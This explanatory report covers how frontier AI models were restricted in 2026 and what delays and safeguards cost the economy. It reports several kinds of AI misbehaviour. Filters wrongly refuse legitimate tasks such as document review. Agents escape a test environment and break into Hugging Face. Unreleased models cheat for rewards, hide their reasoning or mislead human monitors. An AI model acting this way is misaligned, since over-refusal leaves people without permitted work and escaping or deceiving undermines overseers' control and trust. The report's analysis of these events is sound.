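# Restricted frontier AI models and the spread of AI capability through the economy

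## What closed, safeguarded and open models are, and what diffusion means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the company that trains it largely decides who else may use it. In 2026, OpenAI's engineers worked with GPT-6 Astra before ordinary customers could buy it. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, as saying that Astra was probably the company's "biggest competitive advantage" in that period and that it moved some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux has a product to sell, so the six-month figure may be too high, but a software firm doing similar work could not get the same help.

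Developers and governments hold models back by keeping them in-house, releasing them late, selling them only to approved customers, or adding safeguards, meaning refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop a released model from doing certain tasks. Critics say that this slows the economic use of AI. Some add that, under certain conditions, it lets lab capital (the owners of frontier AI companies and of the assets those companies control) keep most of the gains from that use. An opposing claim is that fast, ungoverned spread can provoke an overreaction, meaning a response that does more harm than it prevents, even judged by what people knew at the time.

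### The scale of release options

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) provides the standard classification of release options. It sorts systems from 2018 to 2022 into six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted on a website, reachable through a programming interface (an API), downloadable, and fully open. More openness makes outside research and audits easier and misuse harder to control. The middle levels mostly describe the technical means of access. For economic use, it matters more who may buy the model and which tasks the seller blocks. On that basis, the options of 2026 fall into five categories.

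| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Internal-only | The developer's own staff | Everything |
| Trusted access | Customers that the developer or a government has approved | Who stays approved, and for what purpose |
| Safeguarded general release | Anyone who pays, except for blocked tasks | Which tasks to block, the price, withdrawal |
| Ordinary closed release | Anyone who pays | Usage rules, the price, withdrawal |
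| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware, or with a host who has it | Very little once the files are out |

Nearly every model starts out internal-only. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reported that this period usually lasts months, which developers spend partly on safety tests. Some models stay internal for longer. Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) drew attention to an Anthropic risk report that described an internal "Model 2", which outperformed anything the company then offered to outsiders. Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said that, by November 2026, both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones. The output of such a model can still reach people who can't use the model itself. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used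 an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and other mathematicians can use that proof.

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, which makes it easy to compare safeguarded general release with trusted access. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is available to all users with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which is priced the same.

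The safeguards affect some customers more than others. When the earlier Fable 5 came out in June, queries on certain topics went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average and that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests. An accountant might never trigger the filters, while a firm that tests networks for security holes might trigger them all day.

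The line between a safeguarded release and an ordinary closed one is blurry, since almost every commercial model refuses some requests. It's best to treat the difference as a matter of degree, measured by how much legitimate work the seller blocks that the model could do well.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its behaviour. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) use "open-weight" only for models whose weights anyone can download and modify. They avoid "open source" because many such releases leave out the training data or the full code, and nobody can reproduce the model from scratch without them. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards by training it a little further, and the developer can't recall the files. Licence terms do little to limit use either. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military users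 adopted Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it.

### Closed does not mean restricted

A closed model is one whose weights the developer doesn't release. A restricted model is one that some would-be customers can't use, or can't use fully. A closed model isn't necessarily restricted, though people often confuse the two. ChatGPT, for example, has always run on closed models, and the public could use it from the day it launched.

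A closed model can be easier to use than an open one. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated what it took to run the leading models of early 2025. Even a compressed version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at about $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. The hardware for DeepSeek v3 came to $256,000. Users of OpenAI's closed GPT-4 needed none of this hardware and paid $10 per million input tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

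That comparison is a bit unfair to open weights, because a firm can pay a host to run the model. The same paper lists DeepSeek v3 through an API at $0.27 or less per million input tokens, a small fraction of GPT-4's price. These models are long out of date, but the distinction still holds. Whether a model's weights are open determines who can copy and alter it. Whether a dentist's office or a car-parts supplier can use it depends on price, ease of use, and whether the seller will serve them.

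### Three meanings of diffusion

"Diffusion" causes even more trouble than "closed", because people use it for three different things.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) use "diffusion" to mean the spread of the ability to build AI models with a given capability. They write a model's performance as p = f(i), where i is the developer's spending on computing power for training. As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, f rises every year, so developers can reach a given performance for less money or get better performance for the same money. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A capability can therefore spread to many developers while the biggest spender stays ahead. The catch-up lag is the time other developers need to match an earlier frontier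 model.

Customers gaining access to a model is a separate event, and the developer controls its timing. The release delay is the time from a lab's first internal use of a model to its general availability. It is easy to understate if the count starts at the first limited release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports less than three months between Anthropic limiting its first Mythos model to a handful of organisations and selling a public model of the same class, but the release delay starts earlier, when Anthropic's own staff first used the model.

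The release delay also differs from the access gap, which is the difference between what a lab's staff can do with its best model and what outsiders can do with the best model available to them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, points out that when progress speeds up, the same release delay produces a larger access gap.

Diffusion can also mean productive use, which is what economists usually care about and what the word should mean when unqualified. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor split the rise of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from a review on the legal site Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a better legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms widely adopt the tool. The adoption lag is the time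 between a capability becoming available and an organisation using it productively.

Suppose a lab puts a new model on general sale. Every law firm in the country now has access to it, but no rival lab can build an equivalent yet, and no firm has changed how it drafts contracts. A year later, a rival matches the model and publishes the weights. The ability to build such a model has spread, but the firms may still draft contracts the same way. Then one firm buys a research tool that runs on last year's model, retrains its junior lawyers and halves the hours it spends on case searches. Productive use has increased, even though no new model has been released and no one has gained access.

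Liberty makes a related point by multiplying a model's quality by how well an organisation uses it, so a weaker model in a well-organised company can beat a stronger one in a slow company. The formula is a rule of thumb with no data behind it, but it shows a weakness in the claim that restriction slows the economy. Withholding a model directly reduces access to it, but this reduces output only if firms would have made good use of the model in the meantime.

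### Surplus and value capture

The claim about lab capital needs a few terms from economics. Surplus is the value of a use minus the cost of providing it, and the price determines how the seller and the user split it. If a lab spends $10 on computing for a contract review that is worth $100 to a firm, and charges the firm $40, the surplus is $90. The lab keeps $30, which is its margin, and the firm keeps $60. The lab's value capture is the share of the surplus that it keeps, in this case one third.

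The lab can't charge $99 mainly because of the firm's next-best option. Suppose an older model does a rougher review, worth $70 to the firm, for $15. That would leave the firm $55 ahead, so it won't pay more than $45 for the better review, and the lab's margin can't exceed $35. Without the older model, the firm would pay up to $100.

A lab that refuses to sell does not gain the $90, because the surplus from that review is never created, unless the lab starts reviewing contracts itself or uses the scarce computing power for something worth more. When a lab does earn a margin, it has to cover training runs, salaries and other costs before any of that money adds to its capital.

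Prices alone are therefore weak evidence of who gains. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* gives the price of Claude Mythos Preview, the first restricted Mythos model, as $25 per million input tokens after the partners' free credits ran out. Its successor in June cost $10, and version 5.2 in November cost $8. Customers paid less per token, but this doesn't establish whether Anthropic's share of the surplus fell, because its costs and the value of the work to customers may also have changed.

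### From GPT-2 to structured access

OpenAI made the first famous attempt to hold back a language model in 2019. In February it announced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, because it worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

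*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI spread the release over nine months so that it could study each size before releasing the next, and so that researchers and the public would have time to adapt. During that time, four universities and institutes examined the model under special agreements, an early form of trusted access. OpenAI's monitoring found some discussion of misuse but minimal evidence of actual misuse, though it couldn't see what governments or skilled criminals were doing. This result could mean that the delay worked or that the model was never very dangerous, and the record doesn't show which.

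GPT-2 also shows that people can gain the ability to build a model before they get access to it. While OpenAI was still withholding the full model, students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University replicated it. One decided against publishing, and another group released a similar model, partly to show that it could. OpenAI conceded that secrecy was no longer workable once motivated people could reproduce the results.

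*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed that developers let people use a model without giving them its weights, which can be copied. The model runs on the developer's servers, and customers send it queries. "Use controls" govern who may use the model and for what. "Modification and reproduction controls" stop users from altering the model or building their own version to get around the rules. Shevlane's early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users reached through an API. OpenAI could refuse some uses, watch for violations and change the rules later.

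The aim was to keep dangerous capabilities out of general reach while leaving the safe ones widely usable. GPT-2's release doesn't meet that standard, and Shevlane calls it selective disclosure. A smaller model is worse at harmless tasks as well as dangerous ones, and once people have a copy, the developer can't control how they use it. Microsoft's chatbot DialoGPT had a similar problem. Its researchers feared offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online got the model's full capabilities, and the rest couldn't use it at all.

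One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the developer's hands. Shevlane accepts this concern and answers that governments or independent bodies could set the access rules. That answer depends on how good the outside oversight is, and a company that sells access has a commercial interest in what the rules allow. Shevlane also doubts that distributing a technology widely spreads power very evenly. Wide availability of handcuffs, for example, mostly helps the police, who have the legal right to use them.

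According to The Decoder, the industry mostly tested its models, added safeguards and released them over the next few years. Meta also released the weights of its LLaMA models during this period. Outright withholding returned in the spring of 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, which reports its safety tests, that it had decided not to make the model generally available because of the large jump in capabilities. It still hoped to offer models of that class at scale once it had better safeguards. The developer Simon Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, called the extra time for security teams a reasonable trade-off.

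## How access to frontier models was restricted in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview was the first of several models that customers had to wait for or apply to use in 2026. OpenAI held back two models over the summer, and US officials began asking developers to let them examine new models before customers could use them.

### Five sources of an access gap

The LessWrong post *Model access for third-parties* (2026) offers a useful way to sort these events. Its author, writing in late June, listed five reasons why a lab's own staff might have better AI than outsiders do, starting with the one the author expected to matter most:

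1. Non-release: the developer never offers its best model to outsiders, or supplies it only to a few partners.
2. Release delay: outsiders get the model, but later than staff do.
3. Safeguards: outsiders get the model with refusals and filters that may not apply to staff.
4. Cost and rate limits: the price is too high for outsiders, or the developer caps how much they can use the model.
5. No access to fine-tuning: staff can train the model further on their own tasks and outsiders can't.

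The order is meant for safety researchers and auditors, and it might differ for a bank or a hospital. An auditor, for example, may need to see how a model behaves without its filters.

The author also expected safeguards to matter little, partly because labs might impose them on their own staff and partly because identity checks could let trusted outsiders skip them. Some researchers disagreed in the comments. One wrote that cybersecurity filters had been "a huge issue" for research on controlling AI systems. Another, from the research organisation Forethought, wrote that Claude Fable fairly often blocked ordinary work such as reviewing documents. These complaints come from a handful of people in an unusual line of work, so they are weak evidence of how often filters would block a typical firm's work.

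Fine-tuning played little part in the events of 2026. The author thought outsiders would lose little without fine-tuning access, because a model that a lab has tuned well for its own work should also do well on similar work elsewhere. A firm with unusual tasks could lose more. One commenter pointed out that a fine-tuning service can leak trade secrets and make misuse easier, which gives labs reason to be cautious about offering one.

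### Selling only to approved customers

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to organisations it admitted to Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work announced on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could scan their own code and open-source code for flaws. It offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits.

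Anthropic restricted the model because it had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could write code to exploit them. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic wanted software makers to repair such flaws before attackers had similar tools. It planned to test the safeguards for a wider release on a weaker model first.

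It's harder to say what the public lost in April. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. Still, Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model with the highest scores yet on a range of coding tests, and the restriction also shut out companies that wanted it for ordinary work such as building payroll software.

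So were many security firms. Leicht, in *Cut Off*, describes start-ups, consultancies and allied governments scrolling down the list of partners and finding a small selection of US corporations. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, organisations spent the next two months lobbying Anthropic to let them in. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more places. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the new organisations, which all had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first, came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and telecoms companies and healthcare providers.

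OpenAI chose a narrower restriction that spring. It put GPT-5.5 on general sale in April and held back only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version with fewer guardrails, which it began offering in a limited preview on 7 May (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). OpenAI then built Trusted Access for Cyber, its vetting scheme for security work, into Daybreak, a set of security products that CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes as more open than Mythos but still carefully gated. An accountant lost nothing under this arrangement, because the security teams started from the same model that was on general sale.

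According to OpenAI's instructions, Daybreak also accepts applications for its Blue tier from individuals, companies and governments, although an administrator has to submit a company's application. One approval covers both the API and ChatGPT. Daybreak also has a Red tier. OpenAI restricts the whole programme to authorised defensive work.

Anthropic moved towards a similar arrangement over the following months. On 9 June it released Fable 5, the filtered version, to the public and offered Mythos 5 to its existing partners. On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers and moved Glasswing's members into one of them. Security teams could then apply for access under a published scheme, whereas in April access had depended largely on Anthropic's choice of partners.

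### The executive order

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It told federal agencies to design a voluntary vetting scheme within 60 days. They were to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners.

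The order's 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, though news reports often described them as ending at public release. The public may have to wait longer. If a developer used the full 30 days and then kept the model among its partners for another month, everyone else would wait two months. However, the order doesn't require any wait, and it rules out reading its vetting provisions as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

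The agencies settled the details at a White House meeting with the main AI companies on 4 August, but the government kept them private. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only participating companies would see them. Fortune (2026) adds that neither the thresholds nor the list of trusted partners was public. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that lower-cost open models would be exempt, so the scheme would apply mainly to expensive and closed ones.

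Secrecy was a practical problem for customers as well as for critics of the policy, because companies that wanted to become trusted partners had no published rules to follow. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* calls membership possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the White House's testing framework was still unpublished in September.

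### The GPT-5.6 customer list

OpenAI entered the government's vetting process before the agencies had finished designing it. On 26 June it released its new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a small group of customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the government requested the limited release and that OpenAI had told officials who the customers were. The group numbered about 20, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), and OpenAI didn't name them publicly. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been planning an open launch.

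OpenAI complied with the request but argued that a process like this should not become normal, because it kept the best tools from businesses, security teams and foreign partners. OpenAI judged that Sol didn't reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous models. Sol had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, along with some of the building blocks of an attack, but hadn't produced a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI conceded that tests like these can't cover every way of using a model, and gave that uncertainty as a reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release.

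The restriction ended after 13 days, on 9 July, when OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on general sale. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department, had tested the model and that OpenAI had sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The delay was short and probably did little harm to customers who had other good models to use in the meantime, though the 20 or so early customers had a head start over competitors who couldn't buy access.

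Accounts differ on who chose those customers. AsiaOne says the Trump administration approved them, while OpenAI said only that it shared their participation with the government. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had not needed permission and that the government had not given any. Democratic Representative Lori Trahan complained that officials were deciding "company by company" who got the newest model, with no law or process behind them.

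The argument grew in mid-July, when CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration was now choosing which organisations could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic (cited in Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). Quartz (2026) reports that companies would need approval through a new clearinghouse called Gold Eagle before bringing partners into a launch. A White House official again denied that the government approved releases and said that companies decided their timing and scope.

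Both accounts could be partly right. The order's vetting scheme was voluntary, but on 12 June, two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview, the Commerce Department had issued an export-control directive that led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Having just seen this happen to its main rival, OpenAI might have treated a request from officials as an instruction. OpenAI's statement is good evidence that officials influenced who could use GPT-5.6. The broader claim that they had taken over the choice of customers for all new models depends on anonymous sources.

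### OpenAI's delay of Astra

OpenAI began the next delay itself. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. OpenAI's rules required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This time a White House official said that OpenAI had volunteered news of the delay.

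The announcement came soon after OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra wasn't involved. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI took a week to notice the break-in and paused new model training for two weeks to strengthen its internal safeguards. Altman also said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they sometimes pursued goals their developers didn't intend. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* contrasts OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's conclusion days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

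Some observers thought the pause set a good precedent. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that labs should take as long as they need to meet a reasonable standard of safety. Others thought the pause was too little. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* that a temporary pause by one company wouldn't keep humans in charge, and called on governments to stop development of superhuman autonomous systems.

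On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI released it to some Daybreak customers as GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that paying ChatGPT customers and developers would get it "in the coming days".

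That was 27 days after the August announcement. OpenAI hadn't published a release date, so the delay customers experienced may have been shorter. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the strongest cyber functions stayed with a small group of testers after the delay ended. It also reports that OpenAI warned ordinary users that its safeguards could mistakenly slow or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones unrelated to security.

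### Models that stay inside the company

The August dispute over Astra coincided with news of an internal Anthropic model that the company had no plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* covers the company's risk report on the model. Staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, AI agent work and generating data. Model 2 was noticeably better at many of these tasks, although the improvement was smaller than the earlier jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

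Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. It didn't present withholding the model as a safety decision. Its explanation is plausible, since most companies build prototypes they don't sell, but staff don't usually do much of their daily work with a discarded prototype.

By November, employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Outsiders might then get products built on the models but no direct access to them. Mills reports that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Researchers described models that cheated to earn rewards in training, hid their reasoning or gave human monitors misleading accounts of it. Some staff thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted to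 stop training new models.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It added that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests, and cited an earlier delay in training a model to allow for more security work.

Mills's sources were anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a large share of the staff or a vocal minority. But neither company disputed in its reply that the debate was taking place. Anthropic also has a point about internal use, because a model withheld from customers can still reach another company's computers. Fortune reports that an unreleased OpenAI model, which OpenAI has since deactivated, played a key part in the Hugging Face break-in.

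### Rationing by scarce computing power

Developers can also run out of capacity to serve customers. Leicht contrasts AI with ordinary software, where one more copy costs the seller almost nothing. Each request to an AI model uses chips that could serve another customer. When all the chips are in use, the developer has to turn customers away, make them wait or raise the price, even if the model is safe.

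Leicht argues that greater efficiency makes last year's capability cheaper, while the newest models have become more expensive to run. The efficiency gains therefore help firms that only need last year's capability, but not those that have to match the best attackers or competitors. Leicht expected developers to ration the best models more tightly as demand grew, with US companies perhaps getting priority.

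When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol, it planned a July version that would run on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens per second. It limited that version to selected customers at first, while it added capacity, and gave no safety reason for the limit. The slower version was due for general release, so the restriction applied only to the faster speed.

Elsewhere, access depends largely on what users can pay. *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted in June that subscribers to Fable 5 might have to pay for usage credits after an initial period. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists rates of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a job that uses 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens costs $160. The same job costs $320 on a faster service that runs at up to 2.5 times the speed. The same number of tokens would have cost $22 on OpenAI's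 small GPT-5.6 Luna at its launch price, though a weaker model might need more attempts or fail at the job. A large bank can easily afford the fast service, while a start-up might use Luna and accept more mistakes.

More chips or a higher price would end a shortage but not a safety restriction, because neither would make Mythos Preview safer in the hands of a criminal. A release can be limited for both reasons. Leicht notes that Anthropic was so short of computing power that it was looking for spare capacity at other companies' data centres, and a limited launch needs fewer chips than a public one. But Anthropic also gave away up to $100 million in credits for Mythos Preview, and using those credits takes computing power, which suggests that saving chips was not the main reason for the limited launch.

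### What is on sale in December 2026

Customers can now buy stronger models than the ones they had to wait for in the summer. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to developers and to subscribers on Anthropic's main paid plans. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model and the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Google's strongest public models are in its Gemini 4 family. For customers who can pay and whose work doesn't trigger the filters, unlimited access to frontier models has not so far become the exception that Leicht predicted.

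Claude Mythos 5.2 is the main product that most customers still can't buy. It shares an underlying model with Fable, so comparing their scores on the same test gives some idea of how much the filters reduce performance. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable on a benchmark of scientific research tasks. The difference is larger in the restricted fields. Anthropic still sends flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8, but flagged biology questions now go to the newer Opus 5.

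The restrictions of 2026 therefore lasted for very different lengths of time:

| What customers couldn't get | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any Mythos-class model | 7 April | 9 June, with Fable 5 | 9 weeks |
| Fable 5, during its suspension | 12 June | Not before 27 June | At least 2 weeks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | 9 July | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August | Early September | About 4 weeks |
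| Mythos without Fable's filters | 7 April | Continues for unapproved customers | 8 months so far |
| Model 2 | Before August | No release planned as of August | Unknown |

The table counts from the date each restriction became public, so it leaves out the weeks or months in which staff already had the models. It also leaves out the unnamed internal models that worried employees in November. Those models could matter more than anything in the table, because no customer can use them, including customers who never ask about security or biology.

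## How a delay or a safeguard slows economic use

The public got GPT-5.6 Sol 13 days after OpenAI's first customers did, and waited nine weeks for any model of the Mythos class. How much customers lose by waiting depends largely on how quickly the best models are becoming more valuable. If next month's model is barely better than this month's, a customer who gets it a month late loses very little.

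### The cost of a release delay

Suppose the value of using the best existing model grows at a constant rate g, so that at time t it is V(t) = V₀e^(gt), where V₀ is the starting value. If customers get each model after a delay d, the value they get at time t is V(t − d) = V(t)e^(−gd). They therefore lose a share 1 − e^(−gd) of the best model's value.

If value grows by 20% a year, g is the natural logarithm of 1.2, about 0.18, and a three-month delay (0.25 years) loses customers about 4.5% of the current value. If value triples each year, g is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10, and they lose about 24%.

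Three months is close to a delay that really happened. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, according to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The public first got a model of that class 15 weeks later, on 9 June. The formula gives these losses for some of the delays of 2026:

| Delay | Loss if value grows 20% a year | Loss if value triples each year |
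|---|---|---|
| 13 days (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.6% | 3.8% |
| 9 weeks (Mythos class, from its announcement) | 3.1% | 17% |
| 3 months | 4.5% | 24% |
| 15 weeks (Mythos class, from first internal use) | 5.1% | 27% |

These numbers are illustrative, because both growth rates are invented. The formula also assumes that customers use every model fully on the day they get it, and that no other developer sells anything as good while they wait. Both assumptions overstate the loss.

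Assuming steady growth is also a simplification, because value jumps with each new model. If a new model arrived every six months and value tripled each year, customers facing a three-month delay would lose 42% of the value half the time and nothing the rest of the time. The average loss, 21%, is close to the formula's 24%.

A constant delay makes customers worse off, but it doesn't reduce their rate of growth. With a three-month delay, they stay three months behind and advance at the same pace as everyone else. Growth slows only while the delay is getting longer. If the delay lengthens by a month every year, customers get 11 months of progress each year.

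*Model access for third-parties* predicted that delays would lengthen, mainly because governments move slowly and would have more say over releases. It also described pressure toward shorter delays from labs, which need revenue and can speed up their own testing. The delays of 2026 are too few and too varied to show a trend.

### Delays that a firm can absorb

Few firms can use a new model on the day it comes out. They have to redesign work around it, and some of that preparation doesn't require the new model. Suppose a firm needs P months for preparation it can do with older models, then M months for work it can do only with the new one. If it starts preparing on the date the model would have come out without a delay, it reaches productive use after M months plus the longer of P and the delay. The delay therefore postpones productive use only if it is longer than P.

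Suppose an insurer wants to use a model to settle simple claims. Older models make too many mistakes to be worth testing, so the insurer can't usefully prepare or redesign anything until it sees which claims the new model gets right. It needs nine months with the new model before productive use can begin. A three-month delay in access moves that start from month 9 to month 12. If the new system saves $400,000 a month, the delay costs $1.2 million.

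Now suppose the insurer's files are on paper. It needs eight months to scan them, get its lawyers' approval and train staff on an older model, then one month to make adjustments with the new one. It starts settling claims in month 9 whether the new model comes out on time or three months late. An 11-month delay would push the start back by three months.

Some uses need almost no preparation. Anthropic reports that in early testing at the payments company Stripe, Fable 5 took a day to make a change across 50 million lines of code that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. For a job like this, each extra day of delay postpones the result by about a day, though if Stripe had expected to wait much longer than two months, it could have started by hand.

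A firm can absorb a delay only if it knows roughly what it is preparing for. An insurer, for example, can plan for a model that a developer has announced but not released, but not for an internal model it has never heard of. The share of firms that lose time to a delay also depends on what else holds back adoption, which for many may be paperwork or training.

### The same delay when progress speeds up

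*Model access for third-parties* includes figures from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model for a world in which AI progress keeps accelerating. They measure uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software research and development. The last column is derived from the others.

| Date in the scenario | Uplift from the best model | From one three months older | From one six months older | Uplift lost to a three-month delay |
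|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8× | about 2× | about 1.5× | 29% |
| February 2029 | 84× | 9× | 3.3× | 89% |
| May 2029 | 1,700× | 84× | 9× | 95% |

In June 2028 the scenario reaches the Automated Coder, an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By February 2029 AI matches or beats top human experts at virtually all mental work. By May it has reached superintelligence, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all such tasks. In the access post, the two lagged figures for June 2028 have question marks beside them.

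The table comes from a scenario about software research, not the whole economy. The post's author expected the table to overstate the gap for outsiders, who mostly work in fields where AI helps less. Even if an AI company writes software 1,700 times faster, an insurer won't settle claims that much faster. The author also thought short delays had mattered little before Mythos, because each model was only slightly better than the one before.

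The forecasts are sensitive to their assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one parameter in the AI Futures model could move its date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR, which evaluates AI models, thought that estimates of uplift would give forecasts a firmer basis. The AI Futures Project has since given uplift the most weight in its forecasts. It now also accounts for developers having to train a new model before they benefit from better software, which makes very fast progress less likely. Its dates assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

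The largest losses come from assuming that progress accelerates. The AI Futures Project also has a simpler model without that assumption. In the version by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, AI currently doubles the speed of coding at AI companies, and the gain above normal speed doubles every five months. With these numbers, a three-month delay reduces coding speed by about 17% today and by 32% once AI makes coding 20 times faster. The reduction could never exceed 34%, however good the models became.

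### Safeguards as friction

Safeguards can slow customers down even after a model goes on sale. Suppose an AI agent is given a 20-step task, each step has the same chance of being wrongly refused, and a single refusal ends the task. If the safeguards wrongly refuse 5% of steps, the agent finishes 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of its tasks. If they wrongly refuse 1%, it finishes about 82%. Longer tasks fail more often. At the 1% rate, the agent would finish only about 37% of 100-step tasks.

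This treats refusals as independent, but real refusals cluster by subject. If the safeguards refused every step in one task out of 20 and none in the others, the average would still be 5%, but the agent would finish 95% of its tasks, while the customers with the blocked tasks would get nothing done.

Anthropic's published rate for Fable 5, under 5%, also refers to whole sessions. If each session had 20 independent steps, a 5% rate per session would mean a rate of about 0.26% per step.

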